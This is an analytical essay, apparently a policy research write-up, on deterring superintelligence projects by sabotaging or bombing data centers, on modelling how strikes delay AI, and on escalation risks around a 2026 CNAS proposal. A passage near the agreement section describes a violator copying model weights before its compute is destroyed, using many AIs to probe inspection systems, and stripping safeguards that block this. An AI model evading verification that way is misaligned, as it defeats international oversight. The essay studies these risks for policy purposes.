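The figures support "Superintelligence Strategy", the paper that proposed MAIM, on the largest sites. The whole Emirati campus would need 25 mines like Lefdal, and the UAE has no cold fjord water for cooling. Officials there seem to hold a similar view, since they are considering burying only some of the facilities.

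For a covert run, however, even the largest cluster in Koopmanschap and Barten's range would use only half of Lefdal's advertised capacity. If the state already had a suitable mine or bunker, much of the digging would be done, and the estimate that construction would take three to five times as long might not apply. Newer chips do more work per watt than the H100, so a site with the same power supply could train a larger model. A commercial mine might not withstand bombing, but an attacker should not assume that a covert run will be in an ordinary building just because the leading AI companies use ordinary buildings.

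### Cheap attacks and sites that cannot be refitted

American data centers may be vulnerable to attacks far milder than bombing. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) is a study by Edouard and Jeremie Harris of Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on AI and security. During a year of research, they interviewed officials and data center operators and visited one large site with former special forces members who specialize in cyberespionage.

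Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* summarizes the report, which found that one kind of attack could cost as little as $20,000 and shut down a $2 billion data center for six months to a year. Someone had already attempted an attack on one American site that would have taken it offline for months if it had worked. The Harrises think that sites then under construction probably had the same vulnerabilities, and Edouard Harris warned that dozens might turn out to be "essentially stranded assets that can't be retrofitted" to the necessary standard.

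The shutdowns are long because some equipment is slow to replace. Much of it comes mostly or entirely from China and has waiting lists of several years. According to the study, China would probably delay shipments further if it believed the United States was close to superintelligence. In the formula for delay, this would increase *a*, the wait before the project can resume, even if the attack damaged no chips.

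The public version of the study omits the details of the $20,000 attack, for good reason, so outsiders cannot check whether it would work. Even if it did, the delay to the training run could be shorter than the six-month shutdown of the data center. A project with no other chips would be delayed by about six months unless it could move its chips, which would be intact, to a building with working equipment, as Yandex says it did with its supercomputers. A large company could continue the run on other chips it owns.

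Equipment from a rival country could also be secretly sabotaged. *America's Superintelligence Project* warns that a national project built with parts from the existing supply chain could have Chinese devices deep inside its data centers, and that moving production to the United States would take years. Burial and air defense would not protect against sabotaged equipment. Delaney adds that China might only need to claim that it had planted malicious code in an American training run. If the United States could not rule this out, it might not trust the finished model with military work.

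If many existing sites really cannot be refitted, developers have to decide whether to harden a data center before they build it. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, published by IAPS, the think tank where Delaney works, describes the present as an especially important time to act because companies are building so quickly. Developers may have to choose before their governments decide whether they want data centers that a rival can disable.

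### Prudent or provocative

MAIM depends on each side being able to disable the other's projects, so its proponents want to limit the hardening of data centers. Hendrycks and Khoja would take fortification combined with a refusal to negotiate as a sign of hostile intentions, and they expect a race between opaque, heavily fortified projects to cause panic.

Wildeford and Delaney describe the opposite strategy, in which the United States would harden its data centers, make its AI progress hard for a rival to judge, and commit in advance to massive retaliation for any attack. The rival would then be less confident that an attack would work and have more to fear if it tried. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM would be without a shared understanding of red lines and escalation.

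In later work, Delaney's advice depends on the goal. Someone who wants the United States to win the race should favor hardening data centers early and investing in distributed training. Someone who prefers MAIM should oppose the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see what the projects are doing and use cyberattacks instead of missiles. Hardening has a drawback even for the first group, because the time and money it takes could let China catch up.

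The Emirati project complicates Hendrycks and Khoja's argument because the UAE has an obvious reason to harden its data centers that is unrelated to superintelligence. Iran hit the Amazon sites in a war over other matters, and it could do so again. A government that left its data centers exposed to avoid alarming China would also leave them exposed to Iran. The UAE's intentions in hardening them would be fairly clear, but the hardening would also protect a dangerous training run from a state that wanted to stop it.

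Some kinds of protection are probably more provocative than others. Backup power and staff vetting are normal precautions at any important facility, and a rival would learn little from them. A deep tunnel is far more alarming because it can take years to dig and may put the cluster out of reach once finished. A rival that saw the work in satellite images would know that its best chance to attack was before the site opened, as Israel judged with Osirak. Burial could therefore make a data center safer in the long run but more likely to be attacked during construction.

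A rival would have less reason to bomb a buried data center if its own inspectors could go in and check what the chips were being used for. But the rival would still have to trust the owner to keep letting them in. Iran, for example, shut out inspectors after the strikes on its nuclear sites.

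## A model of how long strikes on computing power would delay AI

A state can bury or disperse one training run far more easily than it can protect a whole national AI industry. An attacker that feared a rival's general progress, rather than a single run, might therefore try to destroy most of the rival's computing power. One study simulates such attacks on the United States and China. In its simulations, even extensive attacks delay superintelligence by only about one to five years, and the victim can recover much of that time.

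The study covers only physical attacks on data centers and on the factories that make AI chips. It leaves out cyberattacks, attacks on staff and the wider effects of a war.

### Effective compute

The strike model measures AI progress in effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it:

**E = C × S**

Here *C* is the number of arithmetic operations, and *S* is how much more each operation achieves than it did in a reference year. If a new method reaches the same performance with half as many operations, *S* doubles, and so does effective compute, even without new chips. In the study's forecast, hardware contributes at most about a thousandfold increase by 2030, so any larger gain has to come from *S*.

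An attacker can destroy chips but not algorithms that researchers already know. However, researchers need chips to test new ideas, so a strike also slows later growth in *S*.

The model works in four steps:

1. It sets a target, the effective compute needed to train the AI that the attacker fears. The targets come from the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which forecasts when AI will reach certain milestones. One is an AI that surpasses the best human AI researchers, and another is superintelligence.
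2. It forecasts each country's compute and how much of it will sit in each data center, by extending Epoch AI's data on existing clusters.
3. It uses the AI Futures Project's model of software progress to estimate how quickly that compute will improve the algorithms.
4. It removes the compute that an attack would destroy and repeats the forecast. The delay is the difference between the two dates on which the country reaches the target.

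China's share of world compute is an important and uncertain input. The study starts from about 14%, based on two estimates. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts the chips China has obtained by every route, and a companion article works backward from what Chinese AI models need. The study then lowers the share to 9% by the date of the strike because it assumes the United States will partly suppress smuggling and other routes. The share may already have been that low. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's compute and 3% of the world's, which implies a Chinese share of about 9%.

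### Three levels of attack

In the mildest scenarios, the attacker strikes either the largest data centers or the chip factories. In the medium scenario, the attacker strikes both. In the most severe one, the attacker also destroys 90% of new compute every month.

A simplified example shows why the results differ so much. Suppose a country has 100 units of compute and would triple its total every year if it were not attacked. Each attack destroys 90% of whatever it targets, and the factories take more than two years to recover. The figures below are calculated from these round numbers, not taken from the strike model, and they measure the number of chips rather than AI progress.

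| What the attacker destroys | Compute just after the strike | One year later | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 300 | 900 |
| Data centers | 10 | 210 | 810 |
| Chip production | 100 | 120 | 180 |
| Both | 10 | 30 | 90 |
| Both, and 90% of new compute as it arrives | 10 | 12 | 18 |

Destroying only the data centers causes a large immediate loss of computing power, but the delay shrinks over time. The country in the example is back to 100 units after seven months. It reaches 300 units three months late and 900 units one month late, because the chips it lost are a small fraction of those it goes on to build. In the strike model, too, destroying 50% to 90% of a country's existing compute has very little effect on when it reaches superintelligence.

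Attacking chip production causes a peak delay almost ten times as long. The world has at most about ten factories that make or package the most advanced AI chips, and destroying them would probably remove more than 90% of new compute for years, according to the study. The model limits the attack to two manufacturers, TSMC in Taiwan and SMIC in China. The attack works well only if it happens early, because by the time very powerful models exist, the victim has already installed most of the chips it needs.

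The medium scenario does not raise the peak delay much, but the attack stays effective for longer. A country that has lost its existing chips depends more heavily on new ones, which the damaged factories cannot supply.

The delay is longest when the destruction continues, so that most chips never leave the factory and the attacker destroys most of the rest once they reach a data center. In the model, cutting the leading AI company's present and future compute by 90%, along with attacking chip production, delays superintelligence by about seven and a half years in either country. The delay shrinks to six months as the strike approaches the date training would have finished. An attack during the last year of development causes a delay of no more than three years in any scenario.

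A government would therefore gain the most time by attacking before it had much evidence of danger. If it waited until a rival was clearly close to superintelligence, it would have a better reason to strike but would gain much less time.

### Dozens of targets

The author conservatively estimates that the attacker would need to hit several dozen targets, including data centers in the rival's homeland and parts of the chip supply chain. Each target may contain several data halls, factory buildings or grid connections that the attacker would have to destroy separately. This is fewer than the hundreds Mazarr had in mind, but Ukraine needed a week to hit just four Russian data centers.

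The attack would be harder for China than for the United States, because American computing power is spread across more data centers and China's armed forces are less able to strike far from home. China would also damage its own AI industry by destroying TSMC's factories, because it relies on Nvidia chips that TSMC makes, including smuggled ones. Chinese developers would fall further behind if the United States struck back in kind.

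### Gathering what survives

To make up the losses, the victim's government could seize the compute that survived and give it to one project, as well as obtaining new chips.

The strike model assumes that the leading AI company receives 90% of the country's surviving compute and 90% of any compute built later, and that it uses all of this for research and development. Before the strike, the company would have spent about 37% of its compute on serving customers.

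In the example above, suppose the leading company holds 15 of the country's 100 units and uses 63% of its units, or about 9.5, for research. An attack on both data centers and factories leaves the country with 10 units, and the government gives the company nine of them. A year later the company has 27 units, compared with the 28 it would have had for research without an attack. In the strike model, seizing compute likewise nearly cancels the delay in the medium scenario.

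If the attacker hits only the factories, the seizure can leave the company better off. It would receive 90 units immediately, more than nine times its previous research compute, and would still be well ahead of its original path two years later. In the study's example, a Chinese blockade of Taiwan frightens Washington into concentrating American compute, which could speed up the project the blockade was meant to slow down.

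These results depend on the chips being spread among many companies before the attack. If the leading company already held half the country's compute, its research compute would fall by more than two thirds, from 31.5 units to nine. China may be moving toward such concentration. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the American think tank CSIS, predicts that China will gather its chips into clusters of 100,000 or more so that at least one of its developers can nearly match the American ones. That would help China compete in peacetime, but it would leave fewer chips elsewhere to gather after a strike and give an attacker fewer targets to find.

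Seizing compute would also take time. The surviving chips would be of several types and belong to many owners, and the connections between them might be slow. A project could use scattered chips more easily for experiments than for one large training run. Seizing chips would also hurt their other users. PitchBook (2026), an investment research firm, notes that large data centers also support government work, financial systems and logistics. A government at war might accept those losses, but it would probably need time to decide which services to shut down.

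### Better algorithms during the wait

Researchers would keep improving algorithms on the surviving chips. Algorithms now become about ten times more efficient each year, by one rough estimate. If that pace continued, a project that lost 90% of its chips could train the same model a year later on the remaining tenth, in the same number of days. But the strike would slow the research, so the wait would be longer than a year.

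The size of that slowdown is the hardest part of the calculation, and the strike model may have underestimated it. In its usual form, the AI Futures Model multiplies all the training a project has done by the efficiency of its latest algorithms. This treats old training as if it had used the newest algorithms, so a project that had lost most of its chips would still appear to advance even if it couldn't train a better AI. The strike model uses the same framework for software progress.

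A revised version applies each improvement only to the training that comes after it. With a tenth of the compute, progress is then about six times slower in the median case, with an 80% range of 3.5 to eight times. The slowdown, *N*, follows approximately from

**N = (k × 10^β)^(1/(1 + β))**

where *k* is how many times research effort falls when compute falls tenfold, and *β* describes how quickly further improvements become harder to find. If they do not become harder, *β* is zero and the slowdown is simply *k*. If they become harder extremely quickly, better algorithms are little help and the slowdown approaches 10. With a *k* of 4 and a *β* of 1, for example, it is about 6.3.

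At one sixth of the normal speed, a project with one year of work left would take six years, a delay of five. The 80% range for the delay is two and a half to seven years, most of which lies above the strike model's three-year maximum. The comparison is imperfect because the revised calculation freezes compute after the cut, whereas a country at war would probably still obtain some new chips. But it is a good reason to treat three years as one model's result and not as a firm upper limit.

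The forecast is also very sensitive to growth in compute. With one set of parameters, the AI Futures Model predicts that AI will fully automate coding in 2030. If compute stops growing at the start of 2027, the date moves to 2039, a nine-year delay even though no chips are destroyed. Other parameters would give other dates, but the result supports the study's conclusion that attacking chip production early delays AI far more than destroying existing data centers.

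*A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by the AI evaluator METR, predicts when AI will automate AI research but not how quickly superintelligence will follow. The strike model's three-year maximum applies to that later period, so the forecast cannot settle the matter. The forecast also treats coding and research taste, the judgment of which ideas are worth testing, as a single skill. METR notes that progress could be faster than forecast if superhuman research taste made AI development vastly more efficient. An attacker might then have even less time, and might not recognize the last year of development until it was nearly over.

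### Whether the victim would keep building

The strike model assumes that the country attacked keeps adding compute at the planned pace. This can hold even if the country does not rebuild the data centers it lost, as long as those already under construction open on time. Each month of disruption to construction adds roughly a month to the delay. If every new data center in the simplified example opened six months late, the country would reach 300 units about nine months late rather than three.

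Construction is slow even in peacetime. The first 200 megawatts of the Emirati campus took about 19 months to build. In a 2026 study of data center finances, the Carnegie Endowment found that getting a site powered and running quickly matters more to investors than energy costs or taxes. A one-year delay would cost a typical 100-megawatt American data center more than $500 million over its lifetime. Permits and grid connections cause many delays. A government could waive permits in an emergency, but it could not produce missing electrical equipment as easily.

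Chips may be just as hard to replace. CEPA, an American think tank, reports that TSMC's capacity remained tight even as the company invested near the top of its planned range of $52 billion to $56 billion. A new chip factory takes roughly two to three years to build in Taiwan and about four in Arizona. Existing factories could not quickly make extra chips to replace those a strike destroyed, so the victim would have to rely on chips already on order.

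The attacker could also slow reconstruction without bombing every new site. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) compares data centers that train military AI with the airfields and missile silos on Cold War target lists, but says a rival could also use cyberattacks, interfere with supply chains or stir up local opposition. Many communities already resent data centers and the electricity and water projects that serve them. In wartime, though, an attack might make the public more willing to accept them.

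The assumption that private investment would continue is also doubtful. The study's author concedes that investors and insurers might avoid data centers after an attack, and suggests that governments could pay instead. This would be expensive but not impossible for a great power. OpenAI's Stargate alone involves more than $500 billion over four years, or about $125 billion a year. Builders kept working on the Emirati campus after Iran attacked other data centers in the country, which is weak evidence that investment would continue. But those attacks did not hit the campus, and a sustained effort to destroy every new data center would frighten investors far more.

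A wider war could cause delays that the strike model omits. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) lists damage to power plants and fuel supplies, lower demand for chips, and the diversion of chips to military work. It also quotes Mark Liu, TSMC's chairman at the time, as saying that "nobody can control TSMC by force" and that an invasion would leave its factories inoperable. The paper's overall forecast now looks far too slow, but these obstacles could still make the delay much longer than an estimate based on destroyed chips alone. But a war could also make a government put even more resources into AI.

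The extra time might be hard to use well. An attacker that wanted to negotiate would have given its rival good reason to see it as an enemy. An attacker that wanted safer AI might instead push the rival to move its research into military facilities and concentrate on weapons. Cyberattacks or economic pressure might still deter a rival, according to the study, but nobody has estimated how well these would work.

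### One covert run under an agreement

Strikes look more effective if an agreement limits everyone's chips and the attacker wants to stop one covert run. The attacker might have one or two targets instead of several dozen. More importantly, the destroyed chips would remain a large share of the total, because the total would not be growing rapidly. If the agreement kept a country at 100 units of compute and a strike destroyed 90, the country would still be 90 short two years later. The estimate that progress would be six times slower fits this case better than an open race, because that estimate assumes that compute stays frozen.

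However, the covert project's chips may be a tiny share of what its country owns. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The government could replace a hidden cluster of 10,000 by taking one in every 200 chips from declared data centers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would let large data centers stay in private hands under monitoring. Inspectors would probably notice if a government took those chips or used them for the forbidden run, but they could not physically stop it. The government would have to break the agreement openly, at sites its rivals already knew about.

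If the government wanted to keep the run secret, it would have to find chips elsewhere. The proposed agreement would require owners to report any cluster larger than 16 H100s, and inspectors would also examine sales records and interview people who build data centers. Its drafters still think that clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find. To hide 10,000 replacement chips in groups of 100, the project would need 100 sites and would have to train one model across all of them. In the formula for the delay to a single run, this would mean a longer wait for new machines and a slower replacement cluster.

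Smuggling could weaken these limits. Even the low end of Epoch AI's estimate of the computing power smuggled into China is 290,000 H100-equivalents, enough for 29 clusters of 10,000. Those chips arrived despite American export controls, but many countries could still buy chips freely, which gave smugglers many places to get them. An agreement that tracked every new chip would leave fewer gaps, but it would do little about chips that had already disappeared unless inspectors could find them before they failed or became obsolete.

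Limits on chips also matter less if the project already has AI that can do AI research. Barnett and Scher warn that such a project might need very little time to break out, even with limited compute. They suggest that countries might also have to delete their most capable systems, but verifying the deletion appears difficult.

*Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, by the research organization Forethought, raises a related problem with enforcing an agreement by destroying a violator's compute. The violator might copy its weights and algorithmic discoveries to another location just before losing its data centers, which would give it a decisive head start in the race to rebuild. It could also use millions of expert-level AIs to search for weaknesses in the inspection system. Forethought therefore proposes that AI systems everywhere have safeguards that block this kind of search, although a violator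 would have a strong incentive to remove them.

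## The 2026 proposal to prepare strikes on Chinese data centers, and the risk of escalation

Bombing data centers in another great power's homeland could start a war. In August 2026, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, nevertheless published a report urging the US government to study how it might stop China from developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at a wide variety of tasks. Jacob Stokes, who wrote the report, worked on national security in the Obama administration and is now deputy director of the think tank's Indo-Pacific program. He discussed the proposal at an online event a week later, and some press accounts confuse what he said there with what he wrote.

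### What Stokes wrote

CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) recommends a scenario exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene against a Chinese AGI project. It also advises preparing to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets it first. The Star's *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026) reports that Stokes wants the government to consider diplomacy, espionage, cyberattacks and military force, including preventive strikes on the data centers that train a Chinese AGI. Planners would have to decide which buildings to hit and with which weapons, and weigh the risk of a general war.

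Stokes considers bombing more likely to cause escalation than cyberattacks. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes his view that cyberattacks on an AGI project "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". Ordinary bombs could destroy the data centers, but Stokes writes that using them would cross a major threshold in relations between the two countries. The French article *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager* reports that he calls bombing the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war.

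Some evidence supports his view of cyberattacks. In a survey experiment that Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider published in 2019, Americans were less willing to retaliate with force for a cyberattack than for a conventional or nuclear attack with the same effects. But Chinese leaders who had just lost a project they considered vital might react differently from ordinary Americans answering questions about a hypothetical attack.

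Other parts of the report weaken the case for bombing. Stokes writes that AGI would not automatically make either country dominant, because a government would still have to turn it into wealth and military power, which might sometimes be unworkable. He also doubts that AGI is the main goal of China's AI developers, and warns that it may arrive gradually or without outsiders noticing. A government that accepted these points would have less reason to risk a war and would find it harder to know when to strike.

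### What he said at the event

At the event on September 3, Stokes said that the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and others should start working out what information would justify such measures. He compared this to the early nuclear age, when policymakers learned how the weapons worked and then based policy on that knowledge. Wilkins quotes the comparison as if it came from the report.

The report recommends an exercise, which officials can hold in a conference room. The remarks at the event go further, because agencies that identified gaps in their intelligence would probably try to fill them. China might notice American spies gathering information on its data centers, and it could not easily tell whether they were preparing a study or an attack.

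William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, called it the height of recklessness to strike data centers over how China might or might not use them. This objection is strongest against Stokes's scenario, which is an open race. If China had agreed not to train such a model but was secretly doing so, the attacker would have a better justification, though Chinese leaders might still retaliate.

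### The reaction in China

The Chinese news site Guancha responded on September 4 with *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心*, which accuses CNAS of using a technology that does not yet exist to justify attacking civilian infrastructure. The article acknowledges that a think tank's report is not a government decision, but says that openly discussing such strikes poisons the atmosphere. Kankan News interviewed Peng Jiahao, a researcher at a Shanghai AI institute, for *人工智能专家：妄言攻击中国数据中心因为美国急了* (2026), whose headline attributes the proposal to American desperation.

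Hu Xijin, a former editor of the state newspaper Global Times, threatened that China would retaliate beyond the Asia-Pacific region and fire missiles at the American mainland if the United States attacked Chinese data centers, according to SETN's Taiwanese report *華府智庫籲白宮「考慮軍事打擊中國1處」！中共戰狼嗆：飛彈打美國本土*.

Hu does not speak for the Chinese government, so his threat is weak evidence of what it would do. But the reaction illustrates how easily one side can mistake the other's planning for a threat. If a Chinese institute published a similar study of strikes on data centers in Virginia, American commentators would probably react just as badly.

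### The debate over China's bomb in 1963 and 1964

The United States has considered attacking a Chinese weapons program before. In the early 1960s, American intelligence saw that China was nearing a nuclear test, which President John F. Kennedy regarded as a grave danger. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson reconstructed what followed from declassified documents in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, an article in the journal International Security.

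In April 1963, the American military chiefs sent the Pentagon's civilian leaders a list of options for dealing with China's nuclear program. It included sabotage, a naval blockade, an invasion by Chinese Nationalist forces from Taiwan, conventional air attacks on the nuclear plants, and the use of a tactical nuclear weapon. In July, Kennedy told Averell Harriman, his negotiator at the test-ban talks in Moscow, to find out whether Nikita Khrushchev would act against the program or accept American action. Khrushchev was not interested. In September, Kennedy discussed commando raids with Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's president, and questioned whether aircraft could deliver 300 to 500 men to such distant targets.

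Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, made the main arguments for restraint. He expected China's arsenal to be small and its leaders to be cautious about using it. In April 1964 he compared four kinds of attack: American bombing, bombing by Taiwan, sabotage by agents already in China, and a parachute raid from Taiwan. He concluded that even a successful attack would shut the plants down for perhaps four or five years, and that the United States might not have found them all. He judged that the danger from a Chinese bomb did not justify the political damage and military risks of an attack.

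President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers reached a similar conclusion on September 15, 1964. They would rather let China test a nuclear bomb than launch an unprovoked attack, though they would reconsider if the United States and China were already fighting for other reasons. They also wanted to explore joint action with the Soviet Union, but the Soviet ambassador showed no interest. China tested its first bomb on October 16.

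The test revealed serious errors in American intelligence. In August, analysts had estimated that China would probably not test before the end of the year. They had also expected a plutonium bomb, but this one used enriched uranium. They had wrongly identified a plant at Baotou as a source of plutonium, so bombing it would have hit the wrong part of the program.

China tested a hydrogen bomb in 1967. Two years later, during fighting on the Soviet-Chinese border, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react to a Soviet attack on China's nuclear plants. President Richard Nixon did not want the Soviet Union to crush China, and he visited Beijing in 1972. American officials could not have foreseen this shift when they chose restraint. Although the United States now faces a Chinese arsenal of more than 600 warheads, the worst fears of 1964 have not come true.

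The comparison makes an attack on AI look less attractive. Officials in 1964 rejected an attack expected to cause a delay of four or five years, while in the first section's example, a strike on a covert run gains 52 days if a checkpoint survives. They were also considering an attack on China before it had nuclear weapons. A supporter of strikes can reply that AGI would be far more dangerous than a few Chinese bombs. That difference matters if AGI brings total dominance, but Stokes himself doubts that it would do so automatically.

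### How one attack could lead to a wider war

If the United States bombed a Chinese data center, the most obvious reply would be to bomb an American one. The simulation of strikes on compute found that this would be hard for China, whose forces are less able to fight far from home. China might therefore choose closer targets, such as American bases in Japan and Guam, which would draw in an ally or kill American troops. It could also launch a cyberattack on the American power grid. The missiles that Hu has in mind pose another risk, because most Chinese missiles that can reach the American mainland are nuclear, and American officers could not be sure what an incoming missile was carrying.

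A cyberattack could also lead to war if the victim misunderstood its purpose. Ben Buchanan and Fiona Cunningham argued in *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) that the United States and China could each mistake the other's spying for preparations to attack. Defenders who found an intruder in a data center's network might not be able to tell whether the intruder was copying files, ruining a training run or opening a way into military systems.

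A similar mistake nearly happened in February 1998, when intruders broke into Pentagon computers while the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq. Officials suspected the Iraqi government, but the culprits were two teenagers in California and a young Israeli who helped them. Investigators had time to identify them because the intruders had done little damage. During a crisis over AGI, a government might feel it had to respond sooner.

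Even a planned strike can hit the wrong building. In May 1999, during NATO's war against Yugoslavia, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The CIA had meant to target a Yugoslav military supply office but got its location wrong. The United States apologized and paid compensation, but many Chinese people never believed the bombing was an accident. Beijing suspended military contacts for months, though the two countries did not come close to war.

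The Belgrade case is only partly reassuring, because the United States was able to say it had never meant to attack China. It would have no such excuse after bombing a data center in China that turned out to serve hospitals. The covert run would also continue elsewhere, and its developers would now know someone was looking for it.

### Nuclear threats

Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, the official statement of American nuclear policy, left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Under the review, the United States would consider using nuclear weapons only in extreme circumstances, which could include "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks" on civilians or infrastructure. The 2022 review narrowed this somewhat but still allowed nuclear use in response to a small range of non-nuclear attacks with very serious consequences.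 The United States has never promised not to use nuclear weapons first.

Ruining one training run would probably not meet either standard, since it would kill nobody and leave the country working normally. But a Chinese leader could not be certain that an American president would agree, especially if the president believed the project would decide which country dominated the world. Wildeford and Delaney think China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war.

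China has promised since its first nuclear test in 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, but American planners do not rely on that promise. RAND judges that China can now retaliate after a nuclear attack, and has examined how American long-range strikes in a war could lead China to use nuclear weapons first.

A conventional attack might escalate if Chinese leaders mistook it for an attempt to destroy their nuclear forces. *Would China Go Nuclear?* (2017), by the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge, describes this danger. The location of the data centers could make such a mistake more likely. Bloomberg reported in 2025 that Chinese companies planned large AI data centers in Yiwu, a county in the Hami region of Xinjiang. One of China's new fields of nuclear missile silos is also near Hami. Radar operators who saw bombers or cruise missiles heading there would have very little time to work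 out whether the target was the data centers or the silos.

This risk grows with the size of the attack. A strike on one building far from any nuclear base might not be mistaken for anything else. A campaign against several dozen data centers, factories and power connections would probably begin with attacks on China's air defenses and would look much more like the start of a general war.

### When only missiles are left

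*Against racing to AGI* lists preventive war among the ways AI could lead to catastrophe, defined as at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad. It describes such a war as particularly plausible if the leading state cannot convincingly promise not to use AGI to dominate its rivals. It also raises the concern that better cyber defense would leave those rivals with only the threat of missile strikes.

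A simple inequality helps explain why this would make deterrence less stable. Let *p* be the chance that an attack stops the project, *H* the harm the attacker expects if the project succeeds, *q* the chance that the attack starts a war, and *W* the harm from that war. Ignoring smaller costs, the attack is worthwhile only if

**p × H > q × W**

Suppose a war would be ten times as bad as the rival's success. A cyberattack with a 40% chance of working is worthwhile if the risk of war is below 4%, and a bombing with an 80% chance is worthwhile if the risk is below 8%. If the actual risks are 1% for the cyberattack and 30% for the bombing, the state would choose the cyberattack but not the bombing.

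If the developer's cyber defenses become so good that only bombing would work, its government may conclude that the threat to bomb is a bluff and continue the project. But that government is guessing at how much its rival fears the project. If the rival thinks AGI would be as bad as a war, bombing is worthwhile at any risk below 80%, and the rival attacks. A mild cyberattack could have revealed how much the rival feared the project at much less risk.

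Frelinger and Mueller instead expect a more resilient AI industry to deter conflict. The disagreement is partly about which attacks the industry can survive. If it can survive cyberattacks but not bombs, a frightened rival has a reason to bomb it. If it can survive both, bombing gains the rival very little, although the rival may attack before the protection is finished.

Hendrycks and Khoja attribute the risk of escalation to the AI race itself rather than to MAIM. They say that a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war once it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals' projects or stealing their models. In their view, a clear escalation ladder lowers that risk by letting each side show its alarm through milder steps first. They also reject the charge that threatening sabotage is aggressive, calling it self-defense against a bid for total power.

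Wildeford and Delaney think governments would find that hard to accept, because most people see training AI as normal business and firing missiles at a data center as outrageous. Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as governments come to understand the danger, and note that nuclear deterrence would have sounded absurd in 1930.

The American debate of 1963 and 1964 over China's nuclear program gives each side some support. Officials considered attacking the program without having a doctrine that required it, which fits Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that fear comes before doctrine. But they also considered milder measures, including covert sabotage, and found no safe way to stop the program. An escalation ladder is much less useful if its lower steps do not work, because a state that has tried them has warned its rival and must still choose between bombing and giving up.

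### War games and models

Several games and models have explored parts of such a crisis. In one scenario from RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises, China is running a crash program to build AGI and an American company asks Washington for help. Participants had to judge whether the technical claims about both projects were true. They often favored more investment and looser energy rules, and considered giving AI companies access to sensitive or classified data. They disagreed about how the United States would be in danger if China built AGI first, a question that any government should settle before it considers a strike.

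The organizers of the role-playing game Intelligence Rising reviewed 43 sessions, held over four years, in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024). They found that races between the players were destabilizing and that cooperation was crucial for avoiding catastrophe. These conclusions come from the facilitators' observations, not from a controlled experiment.

Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer ran a more controlled test with 580 players, described in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023). The players acted as the leaders of a nuclear-armed country in a crisis. Some groups had a secret cyber weapon against the enemy's nuclear command system, and some learned that their own system was vulnerable. Overconfidence was a greater danger than fear, because players with the cyber weapon planned more aggressive attacks on the enemy's nuclear forces,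 while fear of being vulnerable did not push players into using nuclear weapons first.

The game was not about AI, but its result is relevant to a state that trusts its ability to sabotage a training run. Such a state might take more risks because it believed it could always disable the rival's project quietly, and then turn to harsher measures if sabotage failed.

RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* uses game theory instead of human players. In its simplest model, both countries grow fastest if they cooperate, but each does better by sabotaging the other, whatever its rival does. The payoffs below are invented to illustrate this. The first number in each cell is the United States' payoff and the second is China's.

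| | China holds back | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **US sabotages** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Sabotage gains a country one point whatever the other does, so both choose it and get two points each instead of the three they would get if neither did. The possibility of a preemptive strike makes the situation in RAND's model even less stable. But in the model, shared dangers such as losing control of AI could also give both countries a reason to cooperate.

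The table leaves out the risk of war. If each country would lose 100 points in a war, sabotage is no longer worthwhile once it has more than a 1% chance of starting one. Leaders probably would not notice a risk that small in the middle of a crisis.

### Talking before and during a crisis

Stokes also favors diplomacy. CNAS's *Sharper* (2026) summarizes an article in which he and his colleague Daniel Remler urged the United States and China to discuss military AI and agree on measures to prevent accidents. Their presidents had told officials in May 2026 to set up a channel for AI talks. After another summit in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue and a separate channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

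If a training run failed for no obvious reason, its owner could use the incident channel to ask, before retaliating, whether the other side was responsible. If American analysts suspected that a Chinese data center was training a forbidden model, Washington could use it to ask for an explanation, although asking would warn the developers. After a strike, the attacker could use it to say that it had hit its only target and planned no further attacks.

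That reassurance is harder to give after covert sabotage. To convince China that an intrusion was aimed only at a training run, the United States would have to admit to the intrusion and perhaps reveal how far it went. If the United States denied the intrusion, the channel would do little to calm Chinese fears, and China might trust it less next time.

The American and Chinese defense ministries have had a telephone link since 2008. In February 2023, shortly after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, the American defense secretary tried to call his Chinese counterpart, who declined to talk.

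## The law on attacking an AI data center

Two separate bodies of international law apply to a strike on a data center. The UN Charter covers whether one state may use force against another. Once fighting starts, the law of armed conflict limits what each side may attack, and it applies equally to the aggressor and the victim. Ukraine, for example, has a right to defend itself against Russia's invasion, but it may attack only military targets.

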